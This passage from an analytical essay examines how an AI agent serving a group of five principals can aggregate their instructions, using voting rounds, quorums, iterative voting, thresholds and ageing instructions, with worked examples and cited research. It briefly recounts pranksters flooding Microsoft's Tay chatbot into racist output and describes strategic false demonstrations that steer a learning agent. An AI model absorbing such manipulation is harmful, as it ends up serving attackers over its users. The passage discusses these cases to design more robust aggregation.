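The drawback of deciding in rounds is that members can't correct the agent between them. If Chloe changes her mind on Tuesday and the next round is on Monday, she has to wait six days, even if hers is the deciding vote. The agent also has to know where one round ends and another begins. A message that Eve sends on Wednesday could be a late vote, a proposal for a new round or a complaint about the last one.

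The order in which people speak doesn't affect the result within a round, but it can when a change in order moves someone into a different round. Suppose Ana, Chloe, Dev and Ben ask for A in the first round, with Ben speaking last, and Eve then asks for B as the only speaker in the second. The agent does B. If Ben and Eve had swapped places, A would have won the first round by 3 to 1 and the second by Ben's single vote, so the agent would have done A even though all five people asked for the same things as before.

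### Replacing a decision only by the group's own procedure

Parliamentary procedure has a stricter version of the round rule. To undo a motion the assembly has already adopted, a member has to move to *rescind* it and the assembly has to vote on that; a later remark to the contrary isn't enough.

*Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American societies follow, gives members three ways to rescind a motion. They can do it with two thirds of the votes cast, with a simple majority of the votes cast if the organisers gave notice beforehand that someone would propose it, or with a majority of the entire membership, with or without notice. In a society of fifty where twenty-six people attend and vote, that means eighteen votes without notice, fourteen with notice, or twenty-six for a majority of the membership. Notice lowers the threshold because the absent members were warned and could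 have come. The assembly can't rescind anything it has already carried out and cannot undo.

A separate motion, to *reconsider*, lets the assembly reopen a vote soon after taking it. In an ordinary meeting, only someone who voted with the winning side can propose it. After a 4–1 vote for A, Eve, the lone dissenter, could not propose reconsidering, but Ana, who voted for A, could if she had second thoughts.

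An agent that works this way has a clear test for each message: whether it is a decision under the group's procedure. Eve's complaint on Wednesday is not, so A stands. But the test favours whatever the group decided first. Suppose the five allow only the two-thirds route and adopt A by 3 to 2. Chloe then changes her mind, and in the next round three members vote to replace A with B. They need four votes, so the agent continues with A, though only two members still want it. If the group had adopted B first, the same three could have kept it.

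Members can also vote to change the procedure itself. Anesi and Buisseret (2022), in *The Politics of Collective Principals*, modelled a group that negotiates repeatedly with one agent, such as a customs union offering an outside country lower tariffs in return for market access. In each period the members inherit a procedure, made up of a voting rule and an order for making proposals. They can replace it before making their offer, but only by a vote under the inherited procedure. Anesi and Buisseret proved that in every equilibrium the group almost surely ends up with a procedure that always gives one member the offer she wants. Her power may not be obvious from the rules, because a simple majority rule with a veto can be enough when combined with control over the order of proposals.

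Power shifts because members are unsure how much the agent will insist on. Some want a generous offer that the agent is certain to accept, but they lack the votes. A wavering member would support it if she could be sure of controlling every future offer. Otherwise she prefers a tougher offer, because the agent's response reveals what it will settle for, and that knowledge limits the harm other members can do her if they take control later. The first group therefore gives her permanent control in exchange for her support for the generous offer now.

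The proof assumes that the players care enough about the short run, and that the agent has its own interests and conceals its costs. An AI agent that only carries out instructions would not fit the model. Still, the members of the customs union lose their shared control through a series of valid votes, and no rule about rescinding decisions prevents it.

### When only Eve turns up

Suppose the group votes 4 to 1 for A this Monday. Next Monday the group holds another round on the same question, but only Eve takes part, and she asks for B.

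Under the plain round rule, B wins 1 to 0 and replaces A. Eve has overridden four people by speaking last, as she could under the newest-instruction rule, except that she had to wait a week. The four might reasonably have stayed away because they thought the matter was settled, and settling matters was supposed to be a benefit of voting in rounds.

The usual remedy is a *quorum*, a minimum number of participants without which a round doesn't count. With a quorum of three, Eve's round fails and A stands. The table shows the trade-off in choosing a quorum for the five members, assuming everyone who attends also votes.

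| Quorum | Fewest votes that can replace A with B | How many members must stay away to block a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

A low quorum lets a few members change the decision while the rest are away, and a high quorum lets a few prevent any change by not turning up. Suppose the quorum is four, and Chloe and Dev have switched to B, so that B would win a full vote by 3 to 2. Ana and Ben can still keep A by staying away, because only three members would then be present.

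With a quorum, voting for an option can also cause it to lose. Suppose the quorum is three and only Dev and Eve take part, both voting for B. The quorum isn't met, so A stands. If Ana then joins the round to defend A, her vote completes the quorum and B wins by 2 to 1.

The group can avoid this by counting votes for the change instead of people in the room. If B needs three votes to replace A, as it would if changes required a majority of the entire membership, Ana can never hurt A by turning up. The drawback is that every absent member in effect supports the existing decision, whatever they last said. Suppose the first round went 3–2 for A, with Dev and Eve against, and only Chloe attends the second and votes for B. B has one of the three votes it needs, so A stands. Under the per-person rule, her vote would join Dev's and Eve's, and the group would switch to B.

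### People steering one robot

Voting in rounds takes time, and an agent that is driving a robot or typing into a form may not have much. In *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011), Lasecki, Murray and colleagues tested how several people can control one machine when decisions come every second. Their system, Legion, sent live video of part of a computer screen to workers recruited online, who pressed keys and clicked the mouse. Legion combined their inputs into a single stream, as if from one person.

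In the first experiment, workers had to drive a small wheeled webcam around some obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away. In the second, they copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet. Each worker earned 5 cents if the crowd finished the task, plus up to 10 more depending on how long it took and how closely the worker agreed with the crowd. The researchers waited for at least three workers before starting and stopped any trial after ten minutes. For each task, they ran ten trials of each method they tested on it.

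| Method | Whose input Legion used | Robot trials completed | Average time for robot (seconds) | Spreadsheet trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One randomly chosen worker's | 4 of 10 | 56.0 | No trials |
| Mob | Everyone's, in order of arrival | 8 of 10 | 205.8 | No trials |
| Vote | The most popular input each second | 8 of 10 | 232.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Active | One random worker's, until that worker went quiet for five seconds | 10 of 10 | 165.7 | 9 of 10 |
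| Leader | That of the worker with the best recent record of agreeing with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 101.7 | 9 of 10 |

Three students who each drove the robot alone in the laboratory averaged 46.3 seconds. Solo control was nearly as fast when it worked, but online workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect. On the robot task, leaders were significantly faster than randomly chosen controllers. The small gap between mob and vote was not statistically significant.

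The mob method comes close to the newest-instruction rule, since each key press takes effect as it arrives. The vote method is a round rule with one-second rounds. At the end of each second, Legion took every worker's most recent input, multiplied it by that worker's weight and carried out the input with the highest total. It then adjusted the weights:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × (total weight of the workers who chose the same input ÷ number of workers voting)

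The constant α is less than 1, so recent agreement with the crowd counts for more than older agreement. If α is 0.9 and our five members each start with a weight of 1, a 4–1 vote for A leaves the four with 0.98 each and Eve with 0.92. Giving a dissenter less weight may be sensible when they are probably careless or have misunderstood the task. It would be hard to justify among principals, because Eve would lose influence just for wanting something different.

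The voting method struggled because it chose single steps rather than plans. A robot can go left or right around an obstacle. If the crowd is closely divided and a few people pause or join in, "left" may win one second and "right" the next, and the robot hits the obstacle, which nobody wanted. In the spreadsheet task, the workers could fill in the cells in many different orders, and the voters never settled on one long enough to finish. A group can avoid this by voting once on the whole route and letting the agent steer. An agent that reapplied the per-person rule at every turn would have the same problem as the crowd.

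The success of the leader method gives some support to putting one person on duty at a time, at least when a task needs quick and consistent choices. But the workers all had the same goal, and their pay depended on reaching it, so the trials didn't test what a leader does when members want to go to different places. Lasecki and colleagues also cautioned that tasks in which errors have consequences may call for slower, more reliable methods.

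When an early version of Legion showed workers which input had won, they copied it to improve their agreement scores, so a group that votes may want to hide the running total until a round closes. Several workers also emailed to say that the interface wasn't following their instructions. The researchers suspected that workers who felt ignored gave up sooner. If they were right, a system without a quorum would leave the decision to whoever remained.

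### One message log under each rule

In the log below, the five members hold a round every Monday and sometimes send messages between rounds. Those messages have no effect under any of the round rules. In the strict version, a simple majority adopts the first decision, but a later round can replace it only if three of the five vote for the change.

By the second Thursday, the members' latest instructions are 3 to 2 for B. The newest-instruction rule and the plain round rule both give B, but the plain round rule does so only because Eve was alone on Monday. The strict round rule still gives A at the end because Chloe sent her request for B between rounds and missed the next vote.

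| What happens | Newest-instruction rule | Round rule, no quorum | Round rule, quorum of three | Strict round rule | Per-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Monday: Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev say A, then Eve says B | B | A (4 to 1) | A (4 to 1) | A (4 to 1) | A (4 to 1) |
| Tuesday: Ana repeats A | A | A | A | A | A (4 to 1) |
| Wednesday: Dev switches to B | B | A | A | A | A (3 to 2) |
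| Second Monday: Eve alone votes, for B | B | B (1 to 0) | A (no quorum) | A (B has one vote of the three it needs) | A (3 to 2) |
| Thursday: Chloe switches to B | B | B | A | A | B (3 to 2) |
| Third Monday: Dev and Eve vote for B, then Ana votes for A | A | B (2 to 1) | B (2 to 1) | A (B has two votes of the three it needs) | B (3 to 2) |

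## How much instability the per-person rule removes

A group's agent can change course because of the order in which people speak, or because someone has changed their mind. The per-person rule completely removes the effect of speaking order, as proved earlier, provided the aggregation rule depends only on the current profile. It reduces the effect of changes of mind but doesn't remove it, and shouldn't, since members need to be able to correct the agent.

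In a closely divided group, the agent can still change course often. Suppose Ana and Ben want A, Dev and Eve want B, and Chloe can't decide. She says A on Monday, B on Tuesday, A on Wednesday and B on Thursday, and the agent does A, B, A and B. A 3–2 majority supports its action each day and nobody has overridden anybody, but anyone who has to plan around the agent is no better off than under the newest-instruction rule.

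Chloe has no special power here, because any member of the majority can reverse the action by switching when the group is split 3 to 2. At 4 to 1, nobody can do it alone. The agent's stability therefore depends on how often the group is split so closely that one switch would reverse the result.

### How often the action changes

Suppose all five members have already spoken. Each new message comes from a member picked at random, who chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin.

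Under the newest-instruction rule, the action changes whenever the new toss differs from the previous one, which happens half the time regardless of the group's size.

Under the per-person rule with majority voting, a single message can change the action only when the members are split 3 to 2, as they are in 20 of the 32 possible profiles. The message has to come from one of the three members in the majority, which has a probability of 3/5, and the toss has to go against that member's old instruction, which has a probability of 1/2. The action therefore changes with probability 20/32 × 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/16, or about 19%.

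For any odd number of members *n*, a message changes the action when the other *n* − 1 members are evenly split and the sender's new toss differs from their old one:

flip rate = ½ × C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) ÷ 2^(*n* − 1)

Here C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the other members. With five members it is 6, which gives ½ × 6/16, or 3/16 as before. For large groups the rate is close to 0.4 ÷ √(*n* − 1), so a group four times the size changes course about half as often per message.

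| Members | Newest-instruction rule: messages that change the action | Per-person majority: messages that change the action | Newest-instruction rule: changes a week | Per-person majority: changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 18.75% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 50% | 8.8% | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 50% | 4.0% | 50.5 | 4.0 |

The last two columns assume that each member sends one message a week on average, so a larger group sends more messages. In *Volatility of Boolean functions*, Jonasson and Steif (2015) studied this process for voting rules in general and proved that the expected number of changes in the outcome per unit of time is the sum of each member's chance of changing it when they redraw. For majority rule, that sum grows in proportion to the square root of the group's size, so a larger group changes course more often per week even though each message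 is less likely to change the outcome.

The changes also tend to come in bursts. Jonasson and Steif found that in very large groups, a given period almost always contains either no changes or a great many. A group with a comfortable majority takes a long time to lose it, but one that has drifted close to a tie can switch majorities repeatedly.

In the same model, the newest-instruction rule changes the action in 20% of messages because of speaking order alone, when nobody has changed their mind. With five members, a message comes from someone other than the previous speaker 4/5 of the time. That person repeats their own earlier instruction half the time, and half of those repetitions contradict the previous speaker, which gives 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 20%. The per-person rule prevents all of these changes. In another 30% of messages, the action changes after the speaker has changed their mind.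 The per-person rule prevents some of these changes too, because the speaker is still outvoted.

Most real members have a lasting preference, which the model can represent by making each toss come up A with probability *p*. The newest-instruction rule then changes the action with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The per-person rate is that figure multiplied by the chance that the other members are evenly split. When *p* is 80%, a group of five changes its action on 32% of messages under the newest-instruction rule and on 4.9% under the per-person rule. The advantage is therefore greatest in groups that largely agree. The model assumes that members decide independently, so we can infer little from it about a group in which one person's change of mind leads several others to change theirs.

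### Ties

The formula works only when an odd number of slots are filled. If Eve leaves hers blank, the other four can tie, and they do in 6 of the 16 possible profiles, which are equally likely if each member's choice is a fair coin toss. The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on how it breaks ties.

| A tie goes to | Messages that change the action | Can speaking order matter? |
|---|---|---|
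| A, always | 18.75% | No |
| Whatever the agent is already doing | 9.4% | Yes |
| The latest speaker's choice | 37.5% | Yes |

If the agent breaks ties by recency, the newest instruction once again wins whenever the group is evenly divided, which gives members a reason to keep repeating themselves.

Staying with the current action is the steadiest of the three options, and people choose it for good reasons. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) considers elections in which several committees are tied, where one might prefer the committee that overlaps most with the previous one, to keep its expertise. But the agent's current action can depend on who spoke first, as the earlier example of a 2–2 tie showed.

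A fixed tie-break avoids this problem but favours one action. The group can make it fairer by drawing lots for the tie-breaking order and announcing the result before anyone votes, as *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) suggests. Neither action has an advantage before the draw, and afterwards the agent still needs only the current profile.

### Majority cycles

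With a third action, C, majority rule may not give an answer at all. Suppose the five members rank the actions as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe and Dev | B | C | A |
| Eve | C | A | B |

A majority of 3 to 2 prefers A to B, and a majority of 4 to 1 prefers B to C. But a majority of 3 to 2 prefers C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in the eighteenth century.

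Suppose the agent holds these rankings in its slots and, whenever someone proposes an alternative, switches to it if a majority prefers it to the current action. If the agent is doing B and Ana proposes A, it switches to A. It then switches to C when Dev proposes it, and back to B when Chloe proposes that, even though nobody has revised their ranking.

A group that compares the actions only once has a related problem, because whoever sets the order of comparison determines the action. If the group first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, the result is C. Starting with B against C gives A, and starting with A against C gives B.

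The agent can avoid both problems by using an aggregation rule that takes all the rankings at once, such as *plurality*, under which the action with the most first choices wins. Here A and B have two first choices each and C has one, so a fixed tie-break decides between A and B. The result no longer depends on who proposed what. But whichever action the agent takes, at least three members would prefer the same alternative, so some majority will always have a reason to press for a change.

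### Actions the agent can't take back

As the comparison with Estonian elections showed, order invariance doesn't protect a group whose agent acts before everyone has spoken. Suppose A means paying a non-refundable deposit and B means keeping the money. Ana speaks first and says A. Her slot is the only one filled, so A leads 1 to 0 and the agent pays. If the other four then say B, they have the majority, but the agent can't get the deposit back.

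Here the first speaker decides, whereas the last speaker decides under the newest-instruction rule. If a group is split 3 to 2 and its members speak in random order, the first speaker belongs to the minority 40% of the time.

The agent could instead wait until three of the five have asked for the same action. If nobody revises, the order in which they speak doesn't matter, because only one action can reach three. If people do revise, order can matter again. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe say A, the agent pays, and then Chloe switches to B and Dev and Eve also say B. If Chloe had sent both her messages before Ana and Ben spoke, A would never have had three instructions, and B would have won 3 to 2.

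A closing time solves this, as it does in a round. With two actions, a member gains nothing by waiting, because their final instruction counts the same whenever they send it. With three or more actions, a member can benefit from watching the others and revising at the last moment, when the others have no time to respond.

### Members who revise in response to each other

So far, members have changed their minds at random, but they may also revise tactically. If only Eve supports her favourite action, she might switch to her second choice to block the one she likes least.

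Researchers study this as *iterative voting*. Everyone casts a vote, sees the result, and may then change their own vote, one person at a time, until nobody wants to. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a Doodle poll, where people can log in at any time and change their answer. Iterative voting is the per-person rule with members who can see the current set of votes and react to it.

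In their 2010 paper, Meir and colleagues asked when this process settles under plurality voting. Their voters change their vote only if doing so immediately produces a result they prefer. The process has settled when no voter can get a preferred result by changing only their own vote, a state called a *Nash equilibrium*.

They proved that the process always settles if three conditions hold: ties have a fixed order, all votes have equal weight, and each voter who moves makes a *best reply*. A best reply is a switch to the voter's favorite among the options that their vote would make the winner. With three options and five voters who start by voting honestly, the process ends after at most 15 changes.

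The proof depends on what happens when a voter deserts a losing option for a new winner. At least two options now have as many votes as the old winner had. One more vote for the deserted option would only restore its old losing score, and even if that vote came from one of the two leaders, the other would still be ahead. No one therefore has a reason to switch to it, and the voters eventually run out of options to desert.

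Relaxing any of the conditions can let the process run forever. Suppose Ben always votes for A and ties go to A. Ana's order of preference is A, B, C and Eve's is C, B, A. At the start Ana is voting for B and Eve for C, so there is a three-way tie and A wins. Eve joins Ana on B, and B wins. Ana then moves to C, which restores the tie, so A wins again. Eve joins her on C, and C wins, so Ana moves back to B and the cycle repeats. If Ana had voted for A instead, it would have won by 2 to 1. Requiring best replies would rule out Ana's moves, because each is to an option that doesn't win.

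Three voters with unequal votes can also cycle, even if they start honestly and make best replies. This matters to groups that give a founder or a parent extra votes. If each tie is broken by a new random draw, the process is certain to settle only from an honest start. Even two voters may never settle if they return to their honest choice whenever doing so doesn't change the result.

In their later paper, Meir and colleagues collected results for other voting rules:

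| Voting rule | How it chooses | Does one-at-a-time revision settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, fixed ties | Most votes wins | Yes, if voters move only to an option that then wins |
| Veto | Each voter rejects one option, and the least rejected wins | Yes, if voters who move make their best reply by rejecting the current winner |
| Approval | Voters support as many options as they like, and the most supported wins | It can cycle, even with best replies, though a suitable limit on replies prevents this |
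| Borda | Options earn points for their place in each ranking | It can cycle |
| Plurality with unequal votes | Greatest total weight wins | It can cycle |

Cycles can also arise from honest starting votes under several more elaborate rules, including the single transferable vote and Ranked Pairs. A group that picks an elaborate rule to deal with majority cycles may therefore find tactical revision harder to contain.

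Votes can settle on a bad result, but plurality limits the damage. If everyone starts by voting honestly, only options that were initially tied for the lead or one vote short of it can win. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) found that revision improves voters' welfare on average, despite poor results in the worst case.

### Revising at the same moment

When people revise at the same time, the vote may not settle even if each revision is a best reply. Suppose Ana and Ben rank A first. Chloe and Eve rank B first, C second and A last, while Dev ranks C first, B second and A last. Ties go to C, then A, then B. If everyone votes honestly, A and B get two votes each and A wins, although three of the five people rank it last.

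Chloe can fix this by switching to C, which then beats A on the tie-break. Dev can fix it by switching to B, which then wins by 3 to 2. Each would rather the other gave way, so both wait. Eve has gone home, leaving her vote for B in place. A minute before the deadline, Chloe and Dev both give in, Chloe switching to C and Dev to B. The totals are the same as before, so A wins. If they had another minute, they could swap back, with the same result. Meir and colleagues used a smaller example of this kind to show that simultaneous revision may never settle.

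A group can avoid such collisions by letting members revise in turn, but then the order matters again. The group settles on B if Dev moves first and on C if Chloe does. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) models a procedure in which everyone who wants to change their vote raises a hand, and one of them, chosen at random, may do so. Its "lazy" and "proactive" voters differ in when they switch and which options they switch to.

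Whether the group settles also depends on how voters think about uncertainty. In *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026), all voters revise at once after each poll. They allow for a small chance that any other vote will change, and they treat a tie as a lottery. In the example above, Chloe would then stay with B, because that gives her an even chance of B, while moving to C would give her only an even chance of C. Dev would move to B, and the group would settle on B after one round.

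More generally, they proved that with honest starting votes and three options, votes settle within one round of revision if the runner-up is at least two votes ahead of third place. Closer races can cycle, and sometimes the winner changes each time round. With only two options, honest votes are stable from the start. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that the outcome depends on how voters handle uncertainty. Sufficiently pessimistic voters settle, but some other kinds cycle.

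Members may also coordinate their revisions. Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026), in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, let any group of voters switch together to an option that they all prefer to the current winner, provided that it then wins. One of their examples has five voters. With our names, Ana and Ben rank the options A, B, C; Chloe ranks them B, A, C; Dev C, A, B; and Eve C, B, A. Ties go to C, then B, then A. The voters can go round like this:

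| Who switches | Profile (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all vote honestly | A, A, B, C, C | C, on the tie-break |
| Chloe, to A | A, A, A, C, C | A |
| Chloe and Eve, to B | A, A, B, C, B | B, on the tie-break |
| Dev, to A | A, A, B, A, B | A |
| Dev and Eve, to C | A, A, B, C, C | C, on the tie-break |

A stable outcome does exist. If Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all vote for A, no group can gain by switching. Goldberg and colleagues proved that voters who start from honest votes can never reach this outcome, because Chloe moves to A only to stop C, and Dev moves to A only to stop B. They also proved that deciding whether such a process settles within a given number of steps is *NP-complete*, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. With five members and three options, a computer can check all 243 full profiles.

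### Exaggerated instructions

Some aggregation rules give members a reason to misstate what they want, even in their first instruction. Suppose the agent sets a budget by averaging five figures. Four members say £100 and Eve wants £120. If she says £120, the average is £104, but if she says £200, it is £120.

Ana can respond the same way. To bring the average back to £100, she has to say £0. Eve then says £300, which returns the average to £120, and Ana can go no lower. Both revised only their own instructions, and the agent followed the per-person rule throughout, but the budget still moved back and forth.

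Fickinger and colleagues worked out this calculation for an agent that learns from people's behaviour. In their main model, each person demonstrates how they would do a task, and the agent looks for a way of acting that matches the average of the demonstrations. A strategic person can work out which false demonstration will pull that average closest to what they want. They showed that a computer can do this quickly, so the calculation isn't hard enough to prevent manipulation.

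Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, is a real case of manipulation. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it a very large number of extreme messages. Keeping only one current instruction per person would have reduced the effect of the repeated messages, as long as the pranksters couldn't open more accounts, but it wouldn't have stopped them from exaggerating.

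A better aggregation rule can help. If the agent takes the middle of the five figures instead of the average, Eve's £200 has no more effect than her honest £120. This works when everyone prefers figures closer to their own ideal, but not for every kind of choice.

Fickinger and colleagues propose using situations in which people have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. For example, three colleagues might each choose a dish for their own lunch, after which the agent orders the most popular dish for everyone's dinner. Anyone who names a dish they don't want then has to eat it for lunch. For three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, the researchers calculated that a third of possible preferences leave room for manipulation when a vote has no direct consequences for the voter. The share falls to a ninth when people care as much about the direct consequences of their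 vote as about the agent's action.

Sending an instruction usually takes almost no effort, so an agent that only reads messages gets little of this protection. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists recent work on encouraging truthful reporting when several parties try to influence one model.

### Requiring a margin before changing course

To steady the agent, the group could require more than a bare majority to change what it is doing. Under the coin-toss model with five members, this has a large effect:

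| Votes needed to switch to the other action | Messages that change the action |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18.75% |
| 4 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.2% |

But the agent now has to remember its current action as well as the current profile, so speaking order matters again. Suppose it is doing A, the profile is A, A, A, A, B, and a switch in either direction takes four votes. Chloe and Dev each change to B, while Ben changes to B and then back to A. The final profile is A, A, B, B, B whatever order the messages arrive in, but the action is not:

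| Order of messages | Most votes for B at any point | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| Ben B, Ben A, Chloe B, Dev B | 3 | A |
| Chloe B, Dev B, Ben B, Ben A | 4 | B |

In the second sequence, Ben's brief change of mind gives B its fourth vote. His return to A doesn't undo the switch, because A now needs four votes too. The deletion condition also fails, because deleting his replaced message would leave the agent on A.

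A margin can also make people less honest, even when there are only two actions. Suppose the agent is doing B. This week A is worth £10 more to Eve, but from next week B will be worth £30 more. If her vote would switch the group to A, and she sees an even chance that it won't switch back in time, she expects to gain £10 and lose £15. She therefore asks for B, even though she prefers A this week.

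In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) modelled groups in this position. Members' preferences shift from one period to the next, and the last decision stands unless enough members vote to change it. Members who look ahead vote partly to protect the decision they expect to want later. As a result, people with very similar preferences can vote like opponents, and if they are patient enough, the group may never change its decision. Requiring more votes for a change makes this worse, because each member also votes more defensively. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), they found that the effect also grows when circumstances are more volatile, which is when a group most needs to adjust.

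They found that fixing the default in advance usually leaves the group better off. With the five members, the agent could do B only while at least four ask for it, and otherwise do A. The action then depends only on the current profile, which restores order invariance. However, this rule permanently favors A and is less stable. Under the coin-toss model, 12.5% of messages would change the action, compared with 4.7% for the margin that works in both directions.

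### Slowing the agent down and asking for confirmation

The group could also let members revise at any time but have the agent check the profile only at set intervals. If it checks after every tenth message, the coin-toss model gives a 46% chance that it changes course at each check. That is about one change every 22 messages, compared with about one every five if it responds immediately. As with rounds, moving a message across a boundary can change what the agent does, but here the effect lasts only until the next check. Urgent corrections also have to wait for the next check, so the group may want to exempt orders to stop.

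A similar-sounding rule that stops the agent from switching again for a day after each switch causes more trouble. Suppose Chloe changes to B at nine o'clock and the agent switches, then Dev changes to A at ten. The agent must keep doing B until the next morning, even though three members oppose it. If Dev had written first, the agent would have stayed with A.

Confirmation works better against mistakes than against indecision. If Chloe hits the wrong button, the agent can ask whether she wants B before it changes course. But if she keeps changing her mind between A and B, she will confirm each change.

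It also matters whom the agent asks. Suppose A leads by 4 to 1 when Chloe sends B by mistake. Her message doesn't change the action, so an agent that asks only when the result is about to change doesn't ask her. Dev then switches to B on purpose, the agent asks him, he confirms, and B wins by 3 to 2 because of Chloe's mistake. If Dev had written first, the agent would have asked Chloe and caught her mistake. The agent should check with all three members whose instructions make up the majority, not just the one who wrote last, before it takes an action it can't undo.

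## How long a silent member's instruction should count

Under the per-person rule, an instruction can still determine what the agent does years after a member gave it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe asked for A five years ago and have said nothing since, and Dev and Eve asked for B this morning. The current profile is A, A, A, B, B, so the agent does A.

Ana may still think A is right, five years after asking for it, and see no reason to repeat herself. If the agent ignored her for being quiet, she would have to send reminders just to keep a vote she already has. But her instruction may also be out of date, and if Ben's and Chloe's are too, Dev and Eve are being outvoted by three opinions that nobody holds any more. The agent can't tell which is the case from its record, which shows only that Ana asked for A five years ago and has said nothing since.

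### A model of ageing instructions

Suppose each member's view switches between A and B at random, once every five years on average. An instruction matches the member's view on the day they send it. After that, it matches whenever they have switched an even number of times since sending it, including zero.

To find the chance of a match, start with the gap between the chance that the instruction matches and the chance that it doesn't. The gap is 1 at first. Every switch moves a member from one side to the other, which changes the gap by twice as much as it changes either side, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.4 a year. After *t* years it is exp(−0.4*t*), and therefore:

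chance that the instruction still matches = (1 + exp(−0.4*t*)) ÷ 2

At five years this is about 0.57. Some 37% of members will never have switched, and another 20% will have switched and come back.

An old instruction for A is therefore still slightly better evidence for A than for B, no matter how old it is. But counting several old instructions together can mislead the agent. Dev and Eve want B today, so A has a majority only if Ana, Ben and Chloe all still want it. The chance of that is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 18%, so the agent's tally of 3 to 2 for A is wrong about what the majority wants more than four times in five.

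| Age of the three As | Chance that each still matches | Chance that A has a real majority | The same, at 0.02 switches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 58% | 94% |
| 2 years | 72% | 38% | 89% |
| 5 years | 57% | 18% | 75% |
| 10 years | 51% | 13% | 58% |

At 0.2 switches a year, the majority is more likely to favor B than A once the three instructions for A are about 16 months old. In the last column, members change their minds a tenth as often, and the tally is still a fair guide after ten years.

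The model assumes that members switch independently, that they all switch at the same rate and equally readily in either direction, and that they never report a switch. The last assumption matters most. If members report nine in ten of their switches, unreported switches happen at only 0.02 a year, and the last column applies even though people change their minds as often as before. For five-year-old instructions, A is still more likely to be the majority's choice as long as members report at least 73% of their switches. They may report that many when they see the agent's work every day and would complain if they disliked it, but they are much less likely to do so for a setting that somebody chose once and never looked at again.

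The chance of a real majority for A at five years also depends on the other assumptions. If half of all people never change their minds and the other half switch 0.4 times a year, the average rate is still 0.2, but the chance rises from 18% to 43%. If instead everyone always changes their mind together in response to the same news, Ana, Ben and Chloe either all still want A or all want B, and the chance is 57%.

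The effect of age also depends on whose instructions are old. When all five members asked for A five years ago, a majority still wants A 63% of the time, and the agent has no better evidence to use. With four old requests for A and one new request for B, the figure is 42%. Age makes the vote count least reliable when one side's instructions are much older than the other's and the vote is close, so no single cut-off date suits every combination of instructions.

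### Four ways to treat an old instruction

The simplest policy is to *count every instruction in full*. It needs no dates, keeps order invariance, and never makes a member repeat herself if her view hasn't changed. Accuracy aside, Ana had a right to instruct the agent, and if the agent sets her instruction aside because it guesses that she has changed her mind, it makes a decision that was hers. This is a good reason for an agent not to invent its own expiry date. It has less force if the five agreed beforehand how long instructions would last, because Ana then knew how long hers would count when she gave it.

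A second policy is to *discount by age*, so that an instruction loses weight as it gets older. In the model, the natural weight is exp(−0.4*t*), which is the chance that the instruction still matches the member's view minus the chance that it doesn't. The difference between the two sides' total weights is then the expected lead among the members' real views. Three five-year-old instructions for A have a total weight of 0.41, so B wins by 2 to 0.41.

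The option with more expected support can differ from the one more likely to have a majority. The weighted vote switches to B when the instructions for A are a little over 12 months old, but A remains more likely than B to have a majority until they are about 16 months old, so between those ages the agent sides with the probable minority.

A more serious problem is that discounting rewards people for repeating themselves. Suppose all five members speak on the same day, split 3 to 2 for A, and nobody changes their mind. Dev and Eve then send B again every morning, while the others stay silent. After about 53 weeks, the three instructions for A have each fallen below two thirds of their original weight, and the agent switches to B. Ana can switch it back by repeating A, but from then on she and the other A supporters have to keep repeating it. Eve alone could outweigh four silent members by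 repeating B for about three and a half years.

Reducing an instruction's weight as it ages causes recency instability, though less than the newest-instruction rule does, because no instruction can weigh more than 1, however often its author repeats it. It also breaks the reordering condition, since swapping two members' messages swaps their ages. When the group is tied, even a small difference in age decides the outcome. If Ana and Ben say A on Monday, Chloe and Dev say B on Tuesday, and Eve is silent, B wins narrowly because its instructions are a day newer. If Ana and Ben repeat themselves on Wednesday, A wins.

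Discounting also gives too little weight to members who never change their minds. They have little reason to write again, so their old instructions are the most reliable ones in the record, yet those instructions lose weight as fast as everyone else's. The agent could estimate a separate rate for each member, but it has almost nothing to base the estimate on when a member has written only once. And if Eve has set her phone to send a message every day, those messages aren't evidence that she still wants what they say.

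Under the third policy, the agent *drops an instruction after a set period of silence*. With a limit of one year, members who write once a year keep their full vote, and writing more often gives them no extra weight. The drawback is that the agent's action can change suddenly on a date unrelated to anyone's views. If Ana, Ben and Chloe last asked for A on 1 March, and Dev and Eve last asked for B on 1 June, the agent does A until the following March, then does B by 2 to 0 until June, when every slot is blank. A member who expects to be away can avoid some of this by giving an instruction its own end date or withdrawing it, so the agent doesn't have to infer anything from silence.

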